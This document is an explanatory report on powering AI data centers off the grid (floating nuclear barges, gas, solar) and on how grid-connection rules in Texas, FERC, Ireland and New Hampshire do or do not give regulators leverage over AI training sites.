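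Three other developers appear in World Nuclear News' *Floating Nuclear Power Plants*, a running list of announcements. Newcleo, in France, leads a consortium with funding for the conceptual design of a barge that could carry several 200 MW reactors. Saltfoss, in Denmark, is working on a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. A Korean institute will spend the next two years on fuel fabrication and corrosion tests for that reactor. Prodigy, in Montreal, has announced a 50 MW marine plant for a site in eastern Canada.

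| Project | Electrical power | Customer | Date promised | Stage, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Akademik Lomonosov* | 70 MW | Pevek and mines | 2010, then 2016 | Operating since December 2019 |
| Baimsky barges | 4 × about 116 MW | Copper mine | Not given | Reactors for first barge built |
| Rosatom export barges | At least 100 MW each | Island in Indonesia | Not given | Agreement |
| ACPR50S, China | 60 MW | Not given | 2020 | Not operating |
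| Core Power | 300 MW | US military | Not given | Proposal |
| Bluecore | 10 MW per barge | Ports, later data centers | "Years away" | Prototype without fuel |
| Newcleo | Several × 200 MW | Not given | Not given | Concept design |
| Saltfoss | 100 MW, going by its name | Not given | Not given | Fuel and materials research |
| Prodigy | 50 MW | Site in eastern Canada | Not given | Announcement |

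The two projects in the table with firm dates missed them, one by nine years and the other by at least six. The newer developers have mostly avoided naming a year. But Atomarine, whose gas-powered barges are supposed to switch to reactors later, advertises 1.5 GW of deployment per year, equivalent to more than twenty *Lomonosovs*.

### A data center and four reactors on one hull

*Pathways to a Low Carbon Future*, a 2025 report from the classification society ABS, describes a concept for a nuclear data center barge developed with the ship designers Herbert Engineering. The barge is 172 meters long and 50 meters wide, with two reactors at the front, two at the back and the computer halls between them. Double walls with an empty space inside separate the halls from the reactors and shield them from radiation. The reactors are so heavy that the designers had to add ballast water under the data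 center to stop the hull from bending at its ends.

Each reactor would produce 50 MW of heat, and together the four would supply up to 70 MW of electricity. The halls would hold 24 blocks of servers and cooling equipment, using the system Nautilus developed after its Stockton barge. Each block would draw 2.5 MW, for a total of 60 MW, leaving about 10 MW for peaks and other equipment. After cooling, about 52 of the 60 MW would be left for the servers. ABS considered Nvidia's H100 servers, which draw 10.2 kW each and contain eight GPUs. The barge could power around 5,100 of these servers, or about 41,000 GPUs.

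Getting rid of the heat is harder than fitting in the servers. Nearly all the electricity turns back into heat inside the chips, so the barge has to shed almost the full 200 MW that its reactors produce. The water it needs follows from how much warmer that water may become:

flow (cubic meters per second) = heat (MW) ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

Warming a cubic meter of water by one degree takes 4.2 megajoules. ABS gives a usual limit of about 10°C on the temperature rise in open water, which requires a flow of nearly 5 cubic meters per second. In rivers and coastal waters the limit can be as low as 2°C, and the barge would then need about 24 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The current has to carry the warm water away, or the barge will draw it in again. ABS wants a sheltered berth with a strong current, which not every harbor has.

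The reactors also respond too slowly to follow AI training, whose power demand can change within milliseconds. ABS expects an advanced reactor to change its output by up to 10 percent of its rated power per minute, or 7 MW for the whole barge. That is fast enough for the case ABS considers, in which demand drops for several hours when users go to bed. ABS suggests using batteries and rescheduling computing jobs to match the reactors, and a training site would need the batteries.

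ABS designed the barge for a pier, where it would have fiber, backup power and staff who live on shore. A shore power connection is optional, but a barge that used one for backup would not be strictly off-grid. ABS says operating farther from shore would be "significantly challenging" because of the data cable, the crew quarters and the lack of backup power. A 200 MW version might still have to go there to find enough cold water. ABS did not study security or environmental effects, and it rates the maturity of the reactor technology as low. The concept shows that the parts fit on a hull of manageable size, but it includes no cost estimate for the barge.

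### Would shipyards make reactors cheaper?

The economic argument for floating plants is that a shipyard can build the same design repeatedly. Builders of land-based plants prepare each site separately and pour around 30,000 tonnes of concrete for 100 MW, by Izmaylov's figures. A shipyard has a permanent workforce, better quality control and no need to wait for foundations. The finished plant can also go to places that could not build one themselves, which is why Reiner (2026), in *Floating Nuclear*, sees the strongest case in remote coasts and small islands that burn imported diesel. The savings are only expected so far, and Izmaylov wrote for the industry's own association, with contributors from Rosatom and Saltfoss.

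Russia's experience offers some support for the expected savings from factory production. The factory that makes the RITM reactors completed four in less than a year and has five more in production, because icebreakers and barges use the same reactor family. No Western developer has a comparable order book, and each is designing a different reactor. A production line saves money only if many customers buy the same model, and Offshore Power Systems planned a factory but lost its customer. Building reactors quickly also did not help Rosatom find shipyard space for the Baimsky hulls.

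A floating plant's mobility is worth less to a data center than to an island. Asante says Bluecore's barges could move away from severe weather, and Digges notes that a floating plant could in theory leave a war zone, although one moored in a harbor would also be a conspicuous target. In either case, the computers would lose power when the plant left.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle to these projects than cost. At its 2015 budget, the *Lomonosov* cost about as much per megawatt as an AI data center earns per megawatt in a year, by Thomas's figures. That revenue also has to cover chips and other expenses, but a developer short of electricity might accept even the *Lomonosov*'s price. Its nine-year delay would be much harder to accept, because developers leave the grid mainly to save time. Outside Russia, none of the companies now proposing floating plants has yet put fuel in a reactor.

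## Can off-grid power reach the scale of frontier AI training?

The *Akademik Lomonosov*'s 70 MW would cover about 7 percent of what the computers at the largest AI campus can draw. Amazon runs that campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. The next largest are xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

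These numbers are estimates. Where Epoch AI knows the chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates power from the cooling equipment. The result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, which gives New Carlisle a likely range of 740 to 1,450 MW. The figures also exclude power for cooling. To cover overhead at peak, Epoch AI by default adds 20 percent for companies like Amazon and Google and 40 percent for others, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 to about 1,320 MW.

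An off-grid site would therefore need about a gigawatt to match today's largest campuses, and probably more to match the largest in 2028. Epoch AI expects five campuses to have more than 1,500 MW of computing by then. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be the largest, at 2,263 MW.

### What one gigawatt takes

The number of machines needed for a gigawatt depends on what each one delivers on average:

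units = 1,000 MW ÷ average output of one unit in MW

| Source | Output assumed for one unit | Units for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| *Akademik Lomonosov* at full power | 70 MW | 15 |
| *Akademik Lomonosov* as in its best year | 28 MW | About 35 |
| Russia's next barges, for the Baimsky mine | 116 MW | 9, plus 3 spares |
| 15 MW offshore wind turbine | 6–8.25 MW | 122–167, plus storage |
| Wave node, if 500 kW is its average | 0.5 MW | 2,000 |
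| Wave node, if 500 kW is its maximum | 0.1–0.175 MW | 5,700–10,000, plus storage |
| Gas engine at the Stargate Frontier campus, Texas | 4.2 MW | 240 |

The estimate of fifteen *Lomonosovs* assumes that every reactor runs at full power all year. The *Lomonosov* averaged 28 MW in 2024. Even at the 40 MW it could have averaged with enough customers, a gigawatt would take 25 such plants. The Baimsky barges are a better guide to what Russia could build next. Nine would supply a gigawatt. With one spare for every three in use, as Rosatom plans at the mine, the total would be twelve.

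Wind turbines have a lower average output than reactors, and operators cannot choose when they produce it. Chin and colleagues estimate that an array of five 15 MW turbines would average 30 to 41 MW, which they consider enough for 30 to 35 MW of computing equipment with some short-duration batteries. That looks optimistic, because an average of 30 MW would leave nothing for cooling, and short-duration batteries cannot power a site through a calm day. A gigawatt load uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a day. Joule, the planned off-grid campus in Utah, has one of the larger battery systems on order at 1.1 GWh, according to Thomas, and it would run a gigawatt load for about 66 minutes. Chin and colleagues' preferred design includes a backup cable to shore, so it would not be off-grid.

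Training tolerates interruptions better than most computing. The operator saves the model's state at intervals and resumes from the last save when the power returns, whereas a customer waiting for an answer during an outage doesn't get one. A wind-powered training site could therefore buy fewer batteries and stop during lulls. But the site would earn nothing from its idle chips, and at the revenue that Thomas reports, the lost income would soon exceed the cost of a gas engine.

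The figure of 2,000 wave nodes assumes that Mocean's target of 500 kilowatts is a steady output. If it is a maximum, the count rises three- to fivefold, because Chin and colleagues give wave machines a capacity factor of only 20 to 35 percent. Wave power is ruled out by the slow data links between nodes, not by the number of machines. Meta's site in El Paso will run on 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts each, nearly the size of a Mocean node, and a gigawatt would take about 2,200 of them. Those generators stand on one piece of land and feed one set of chips, whereas the wave nodes would be scattered over the sea with some chips in each, exchanging data by satellite, which is far too slow for training a large model together.

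Gas is the easiest source to scale. An offshore plant would burn liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until it turns liquid so that tankers can carry it. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. A gigawatt running all year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity.
2. An efficient plant turns about half of the gas's energy into electricity, so it needs 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours of gas.
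3. A tonne of LNG holds about 13,700 kilowatt-hours, which makes about 1.3 million tonnes a year.
4. A large tanker carries about 78,000 tonnes, so the plant needs some 16 cargoes a year, or one every three weeks.

Few data center developers are buying plants that efficient. Only one of the projects in Thomas's survey plans to use the heavy-duty turbines that utilities prefer, mainly because the wait for them is long. At 35 percent efficiency, which is closer to that of a small turbine, the same gigawatt takes about 1.8 million tonnes of LNG a year, or 23 cargoes. LNG terminals routinely handle such volumes, and a barge in port could take its gas from a pipeline instead.

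These counts are for a gigawatt delivered to the site, and a campus with a gigawatt of computers needs more. Epoch AI estimates that Project Jupiter in New Mexico will have about 1,750 MW of computing. The project ordered up to 2,450 MW of fuel cells, or 1.4 times as much.

### What developers have built on land

On land, private power plants have already reached this scale. By mid-2026, xAI had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running at its two Colossus sites, more than 20 times the capacity of the *Lomonosov*.

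xAI is an exception, however. Thomas counts 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with nearly 90 GW between them, more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. He went through hundreds of permits, utility filings, company filings and press releases, then checked the state of each site on satellite images. The result is lopsided:

| Status, mid-2026 | Projects | Generating capacity | Share |
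|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, reached similar totals in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports about 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of them in the United States. BloombergNEF counts only gas power but does so worldwide, while Thomas covers only the United States but includes fuel cells and other sources. Both relied on permits and company announcements, so their agreement about plans is weak evidence that the projects will be built. The figure of 2 GW in operation is better supported because Thomas could see the turbines.

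The two counts differ more on capacity under construction, which is about 7.5 GW in BloombergNEF's count and 1.1 GW in Thomas's table. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The table counts power plants that are being built. Elsewhere in the same survey, Thomas gives a figure of 7.8 GW "under construction", which includes every project where work on the data center has begun, even if no generator has arrived.

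Neither count is limited to off-grid sites. Three-quarters of the operating capacity belongs to xAI, which has since connected Colossus 1 to the grid. Abilene had 360 MW of turbines in mid-2026 and uses them to start training before its full grid connection is ready. The fourth site, in Sterling, Virginia, has 132 MW. All of its electricity comes from its own turbines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, but its owner, Vantage, plans to connect it to the grid eventually. So the largest data center known to be running entirely on its own power may be about an eighth the size of New Carlisle.

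Further growth depends more on permits and money than on engineering. Thomas expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later. He expects the low figure if many projects run into delays like Project Jupiter's, and the high one if every project with a signed tenant finishes on time, which he doubts will happen. Fermi America's Project Matador in Texas, which is supposed to reach 17 GW, has no tenant. Its website describes the project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months.

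### Solar panels instead of gas

In December 2024, a group from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms argued that AI developers should build off-grid solar plants in the American Southwest. Their study, *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough* by Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, modeled solar panels and batteries with gas generators as backup. It estimated that electricity would cost about $93 per megawatt-hour if 44 percent of it came from solar and $109 if 90 percent did, compared with $86 from large gas turbines alone. They thought a motivated developer could have such a plant running in about two years.

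The extra cost is small for an AI company. At 90 percent solar, the extra $23 per megawatt-hour adds up to about $200 million a year for a gigawatt. By Thomas's revenue figures, a gigawatt of AI computing earns that much in about a week. Newkirk and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for solar and batteries. Both arguments hold only if the solar plant is faster to build.

Developers have nevertheless mostly chosen gas. Thomas found that they often promise clean energy but almost always build gas first. The developers of Project Jupiter committed to 500 MW of renewable power by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032, long after the first computers are due. One reason is that gas equipment was easier to get than the queues for large turbines suggested. Developers bought truck-mounted turbines, ship engines and refurbished engine cores from Boeing 747s. GE Vernova says it can install one of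 its mobile turbines in 14 days, and Colossus 1 went from site work to its first running chips in about four months. A two-year solar project is slow beside that, though it compares well with a gas plant waiting for a pipeline.

Solar power also needs a lot of land. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, supplying a constant gigawatt takes about 7.5 million of the panels in the Department of Energy's comparison, plus enough batteries to last each night. No ship or platform could carry more than a tiny fraction of that, so solar power at this scale is an option in deserts but not at sea.

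Developers have adopted the batteries from the 2024 proposal faster than the solar panels. xAI had 324 MW of batteries at Colossus by May 2025, and developers of gas-powered sites now commonly order them to absorb the sudden swings in power demand that AI training causes.

### A frontier training run on one barge

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 cast doubt on the assumption, used so far, that frontier training needs a gigawatt. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some models took far fewer and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news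 report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

The number of chips for a run of this size follows from how fast each chip works and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 12,000 chips to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. At 1.31 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Newkirk and colleagues' model site, they would draw about 15 MW. Allowing for spare capacity and chips that use more power, 20 MW is a safe round number.

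The assumed speed is reasonable but not conservative. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The calculation therefore assumes that each chip does useful work at half its top speed. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers, which halves the top speed, and reaching 40 percent of that lower maximum would be more typical. Under those assumptions, the run needs about 29,000 H100s and 38 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, which reduces the power needed.

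One barge could power a training run that draws 20 MW for 100 days. Seatrium's design generates 30 MW on board, and Samsung's Texas units hold 50 MW each. The *Lomonosov* could also supply enough power when both reactors are running. A developer with less power could train for longer. The Nautilus barge in Stockton, with 6.5 MW, would need about ten months if somebody filled it with suitable chips. Fuel would hardly be a constraint. The run would use 48 million kilowatt-hours, or about 7,000 tonnes of LNG in an efficient plant, so a single tanker cargo could power eleven such runs.

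Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and some frontier models take more computation. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the same arithmetic, that requires about 60,000 chips and 100 MW, the top of the range that Atomarine advertises for one barge. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest public models took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that its next, larger one might take 1.5 × 10^27, which would require 300 MW. Nesov is an outsider, but even his larger guess is well short of a gigawatt.

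Small training runs matter for oversight because rules and monitoring tend to apply only to larger sites. A 20 MW site is well below the 75 MW above which Texas lets the grid operator disconnect a load. It would not appear in Epoch AI's data either, which mostly covers sites of about 100 MW or more, and Epoch AI notes that smaller sites are harder to find. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would verify computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 12,000 chips are enough, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters.

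IT之家 quotes McCandlish as similarly warning that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which by this arithmetic corresponds to about 2 MW for 100 days. The lower threshold would legally cover more models, but a 2 MW site is hard to recognize from its electricity use.

### Why a developer still needs gigawatts

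A company that trains its best model on 20 MW still uses a hundred times as much power for everything else. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also cites forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for each company by the end of 2026.

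Customers account for part of this. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill went to serving customers. Anthropic's spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

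Most research computing goes into work that isn't included in a model's operation count. Before the final run that produces a named model, companies run experiments at various sizes, use models to generate training data, test ideas and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) describe this work in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI. They found that final runs used less than half of research computing at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

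This limits what a lone barge could achieve. The figure of 10^26 operations is for a run by a company that already knows how to do it, and Anthropic learned how on more than a gigawatt. A newcomer with 20 MW and no proven training method would probably waste much of its time on failed runs. A newcomer that had the method, because somebody published it, stole it or took it to a new job, could avoid most of that waste. Off-grid power is therefore already sufficient for a single run, on land or on a barge in port, and the developer's harder problems are acquiring the know-how and 12,000 chips.

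Meeting a whole frontier developer's demand would be harder, at least at sea. Five gigawatts would take 100 of Samsung's 50 MW units or more than 70 *Lomonosovs*, and so far Samsung has not finished a unit and only one *Lomonosov* exists. But the demand does not have to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data centers under development for Anthropic that total 1,428 MW. The smallest is 168 MW, less than Samsung's larger floating design. If shipyards delivered the barges, a developer could move experiments and customer traffic onto them a piece at a time.

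Off-grid power is much closer to this scale on land. Thomas reports that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 GW of capacity at data centers with their own power plants. That is about what forecasters expected the two companies' total capacity to be by the end of 2026. Most of those power plants have not been built yet.

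## What power over a data center does a grid connection give regulators?

A developer who wants to connect a large data center to an American grid has to tell a utility where the site will be and how much power it will draw. The developer then pays for studies and equipment, waits months or years, and accepts that the grid operator can cut the supply in an emergency. Nobody has to ask what the computers will do, but officials still gain a list of planned sites, a chance to refuse them, and a physical way to cut their grid power. In August 2026, the governor of Texas used the chance to refuse sites as leverage to demand facts that have little to do with running a grid.

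### Who decides

Four kinds of organization share the decision. The utility owns the local wires, signs the contract and connects the data center. A state utility commission sets the utility's prices and terms of service. The grid operator runs the high-voltage lines of many utilities as one network and balances supply against demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. It also approves the tariffs (published prices and rules) of six grid operators.

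PJM, whose network stretches from New Jersey to northern Illinois, matters most for data centers. It expects to host up to 70 percent of the data centers still to be built in the United States, according to the law firm White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Texas has its own network and its own operator, ERCOT, which answers to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Much of the Southeast and Northwest has no such operator because the utilities there have kept control of their own lines, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

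### A large load in Texas, from request to curtailment

Texas has set out the procedure in unusual detail. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), or SB 6, covers new or expanded connections above 75 MW, and the commission may lower that threshold. A developer planning a 100 MW data center would go through these steps:

| Step | What the developer does | Who learns what | Who can refuse, delay or cut supply |
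|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Proves a right to the land and discloses similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Utility: place, size and rival sites | Utility, if the request falls short of the rules |
| Study | Pays at least $100,000 | Utility and ERCOT: effect on the lines | Both, through the time they take |
| Deposit and upgrades | Posts security and helps pay for new equipment | Utility: whether the money exists | Utility, until the money arrives |
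| Contract and switch-on | Accepts a plan for cutting its supply, with any equipment needed | Utility and ERCOT: how to cut it off | Utility, until the plan is in place |
| Operation | Reports large backup generators | Utility, then ERCOT: backup capacity | ERCOT, through the utility, in an emergency |

The utility asks about similar requests because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. By August 2026, ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Much of the requested demand is probably speculative.

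The study fee is unlikely to deter many of these developers. By Thomas's revenue figures, a 100 MW AI data center earns $100,000 in less than an hour. The security is larger, but the developer gets it back, minus any debts, as the site reaches its planned demand or if the project withdraws. Before adopting the detailed rules in September 2026, the commission also dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to switch on (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The wait for a connection is a greater burden on developers than these charges. In June, Texas approved a new study process for the queue, with a first group of projects called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

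Little of what the utility learns reaches the public, because SB 6 keeps customer-specific details out of the state's public records. ERCOT may see the information that utilities collect, but an AI regulator, if Texas had one, would need a change in the law to see it.

ERCOT has three ways to reduce a connected site's demand. It can pay large customers to cut back, with at least 24 hours' notice. If an emergency continues after it has used nearly all the services it can buy, it can have the utility order sites with large backup generators to start them or use less power. As a last resort, it can order utilities to cut customers off (firm load shed). The duty to prepare for firm load shed has no 75 MW threshold. It covers any customer connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas facilities, so it can apply to a smaller site that doesn't have to make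 the disclosures.

None of these measures necessarily stops the computing. A data center with enough backup power can obey the second kind of order without turning off a single chip, and it can keep running through the third kind until its fuel runs out. Cutting off grid power matters less as a developer puts more generation on its own side of the meter, and it loses most of its effect on a grid-connected site with a full-size gas plant.

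SB 6 has separate rules for a new data center that would take power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) describes an early case in which the commission required the data center to cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. The review protects the grid from losing a plant it relies on, so it does not apply to a developer who builds a new plant.

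### What Washington has changed since October 2025

The federal government has mostly tried to make connections faster. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to take charge of connecting loads of 20 MW or more to the interstate transmission network. The department wanted standard deposits, joint studies of new data centers and new power plants, and a rule that the customer pays the full cost of network upgrades. State regulators objected because they have traditionally overseen customer connections. Nearly 175 parties sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments.

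FERC dealt first with data centers that share a site with a power plant in PJM's territory. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) explains that PJM had no clear rules for them, and that FERC found this led to unequal treatment. Its order of December 18, 2025, required three new services:

- An interim service supplies power while the utility builds the necessary upgrades, but PJM may interrupt it.
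- Under firm contract demand, the customer reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM has no duty to supply more.
- Under non-firm contract demand, the customer pays for grid power as needed and gets none when the network has no room.

Under the interim and non-firm services, a developer gets power sooner by giving PJM, the grid operator, a broader right to withhold it. But the customers attracted to this are those with a power plant next door, who can keep computing when PJM interrupts their supply.

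On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. It declined to claim the new authority over connections that the Department of Energy had proposed, and it chose a higher size threshold than the department's. Its order to PJM (FERC, 2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of 50 MW or more and a connection above 69 kilovolts.

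The June orders would shorten the delay but increase the other kinds of control. FERC wants studies finished in 60 to 90 days, while some grid operators with an existing process take about nine months. It also wants large customers to supply hourly forecasts and live readings of their demand, and to pay for equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely. Grid operators would have to publish searchable data on each large new load and the estimated cost of the upgrades it needs. Together, these rules would create a public register of large new sites and a continuous private record of their power use, but only for sites on the grid.

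Grid operators are still arguing with FERC about the details. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan under which data centers without matching new generation would lose power first in a shortage. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, five operators had filed reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is four times the upper end of FERC's target, although the review would cover the power plants too.

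### Is this leverage over AI?

Under current rules, a grid connection gives regulators hardly any power over a data center. A utility generally has to serve any customer in its area who meets its published terms, and it may not discriminate unduly between similar customers. It can refuse or delay a data center because the lines are too weak or the developer has not paid, but not because the developer plans to train a dangerous model. In Texas, SB 6 lets the state commission attach conditions to a data center beside an existing power plant only if they are "necessary to maintain system reliability".

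The PJM decision suggests that grid operators have little room to single out particular customers. PJM wanted to treat one group of large customers differently because of a generation shortage, which is the sort of problem a grid operator exists to manage, and FERC still objected. A tariff that singled out frontier AI training without a reliability reason would presumably be even less likely to win FERC's approval.

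The thresholds are another weakness. A site of 20 to 38 MW has enough power for some frontier training runs. The Department of Energy's proposed 20 MW threshold would have covered such a site, but FERC's 50 MW and Texas's 75 MW thresholds do not. Texas's SB 6 also applies only to new or expanded connections, so an owner can replace ordinary servers with AI chips without new permission as long as the site's power demand stays within its contract.

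People who see the grid as a point of control can accept all of this and still argue that legislatures could change the law. The connection process already makes developers identify their sites long before they open and wait for a connection, and it puts a switch on the line. A legislature could also require the owner of any site above 20 MW to agree to report large training runs to an AI regulator before the site is connected. The ban on undue discrimination would not prevent this, because legislatures wrote the ban and can make exceptions to it.

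Texas provides the best evidence for this view. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process and froze approvals until it was finished. In his letter to the commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) explained that some data centers had ignored a survey of their water and power use that state law required them to answer. He therefore made answering a condition of connection, writing that any project that fails to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

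Developers have to disclose much more than their electricity use, including their tax breaks, water sources, cooling technology, noise controls, and who owns and controls the project. SB 6 does not list ownership among its required disclosures, but an AI regulator would want to know it. The same form could easily have included a question about the number of chips or the purpose of the site.

In response to the order, ERCOT suspended the notices it had planned to send to Batch Zero projects four days later, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) puts the audited projects' future demand at 200 GW. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the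 audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

Ireland has gone further and attached a climate policy to the connection. In 2021, its energy regulator told network operators to consider a data center's location, on-site generation and ability to reduce demand before offering a connection, and new offers around Dublin largely stopped. A policy of December 2025 requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition, to cover 80 percent of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. The renewable rule sets a precedent for using the connection to pursue a public goal other than reliability. Data centers could avoid these conditions by staying off the grid, but the government declared in 2022 that data centers running off-grid, mainly on fossil fuels, would not be in line with national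 policy.

American legislators have so far used the grid connection mainly to protect other customers from higher bills. In September 2026, the House passed a bill to limit how much of the cost of serving data centers falls on other customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). A Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*).

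An AI condition on grid connections would also bind only developers who need the grid, a problem Ireland hinted at in its 2022 statement. A light condition, such as filling in a form, would probably cost less than building a private power plant, so most developers would comply. A heavy one, such as a long safety review before connection, would give them another reason to go off-grid. Regulators therefore can't make the condition much more burdensome than going off-grid unless the legislature applies the same rule to off-grid sites, in which case the rule no longer depends on the connection.

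### What New Hampshire's law takes away

A developer who never applies for a grid connection does not appear in the queue and has no utility contract to lose. Abbott's audit covers data centers in ERCOT's connection process, and refusing a connection does not threaten a company that does not want one. This is true in every state, with or without a special law. New Hampshire, Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah have also exempted off-grid suppliers from most utility regulation.

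New Hampshire's exemption, RSA 374:3-c, took effect on August 1, 2025, and is short enough to go through line by line. The New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025) starts by defining who qualifies. A provider can be a person, a company, a cooperative or a municipal agency, and it may generate, transmit, distribute or sell electricity to consumers in any combination. It also has to meet four conditions:

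1. It has no connection to an existing electric network in the state, "for either primary or backup supply".
2. It operates independently of utilities and other regulated companies.
3. It does not occupy or cross a public road or right-of-way.
4. It does not cross the state's border.

The first condition excludes every behind-the-meter site that keeps a grid connection for emergencies. The third could matter just as much on a large campus, because a provider that runs a cable across a town road within the property loses the exemption.

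The definition ends by saying that off-grid providers are not public utilities, and the next paragraph exempts them from Title XXXIV, the part of state law that covers public utilities. The state's utilities commission and Department of Energy therefore lose their powers under that title to supervise these providers. The law defines the date on which a provider "begins operations" but does not require the provider to register or to report that date to anyone, so officials have to find out some other way how many off-grid plants exist.

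The same paragraph keeps all other laws in force, explicitly including highway safety rules and RSA 162-H, the state's law on siting energy facilities. A large plant may therefore still need review by a public authority before construction, and the exemption does not affect any law that regulates AI.

Under the last paragraph, a provider loses the exemption and "immediately" becomes subject to utility law if it connects to the grid, even for backup, or if its system crosses a public road or the state border.

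The exemption matters most to companies that sell power to someone else. A data center that generates electricity for its own use on its own land is often outside utility regulation already, but a separate company that sells it power would count as a utility in many states. New Hampshire's law lets a specialist company build and run the plant without counting as a utility. That makes leaving the grid easier for AI companies that don't want to run power stations.

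The law may attract few users. It forbids using the grid as backup, which most suppliers and customers want, according to Rao Konidena, an energy consultant quoted by Utility Dive (2026). Konidena also warns that if large customers leave the grid, households and small businesses will have to cover more of its fixed costs.

### Senator Cotton's federal bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a federal version, the *DATA Act of 2026*, on January 7, 2026. It would create a new type of utility, the "consumer-regulated electric utility". Such a utility would have to be physically isolated from the grid, with no backup connection, and could serve only new loads that no retail supplier had served before. An existing data center could not leave its current utility for one of these.

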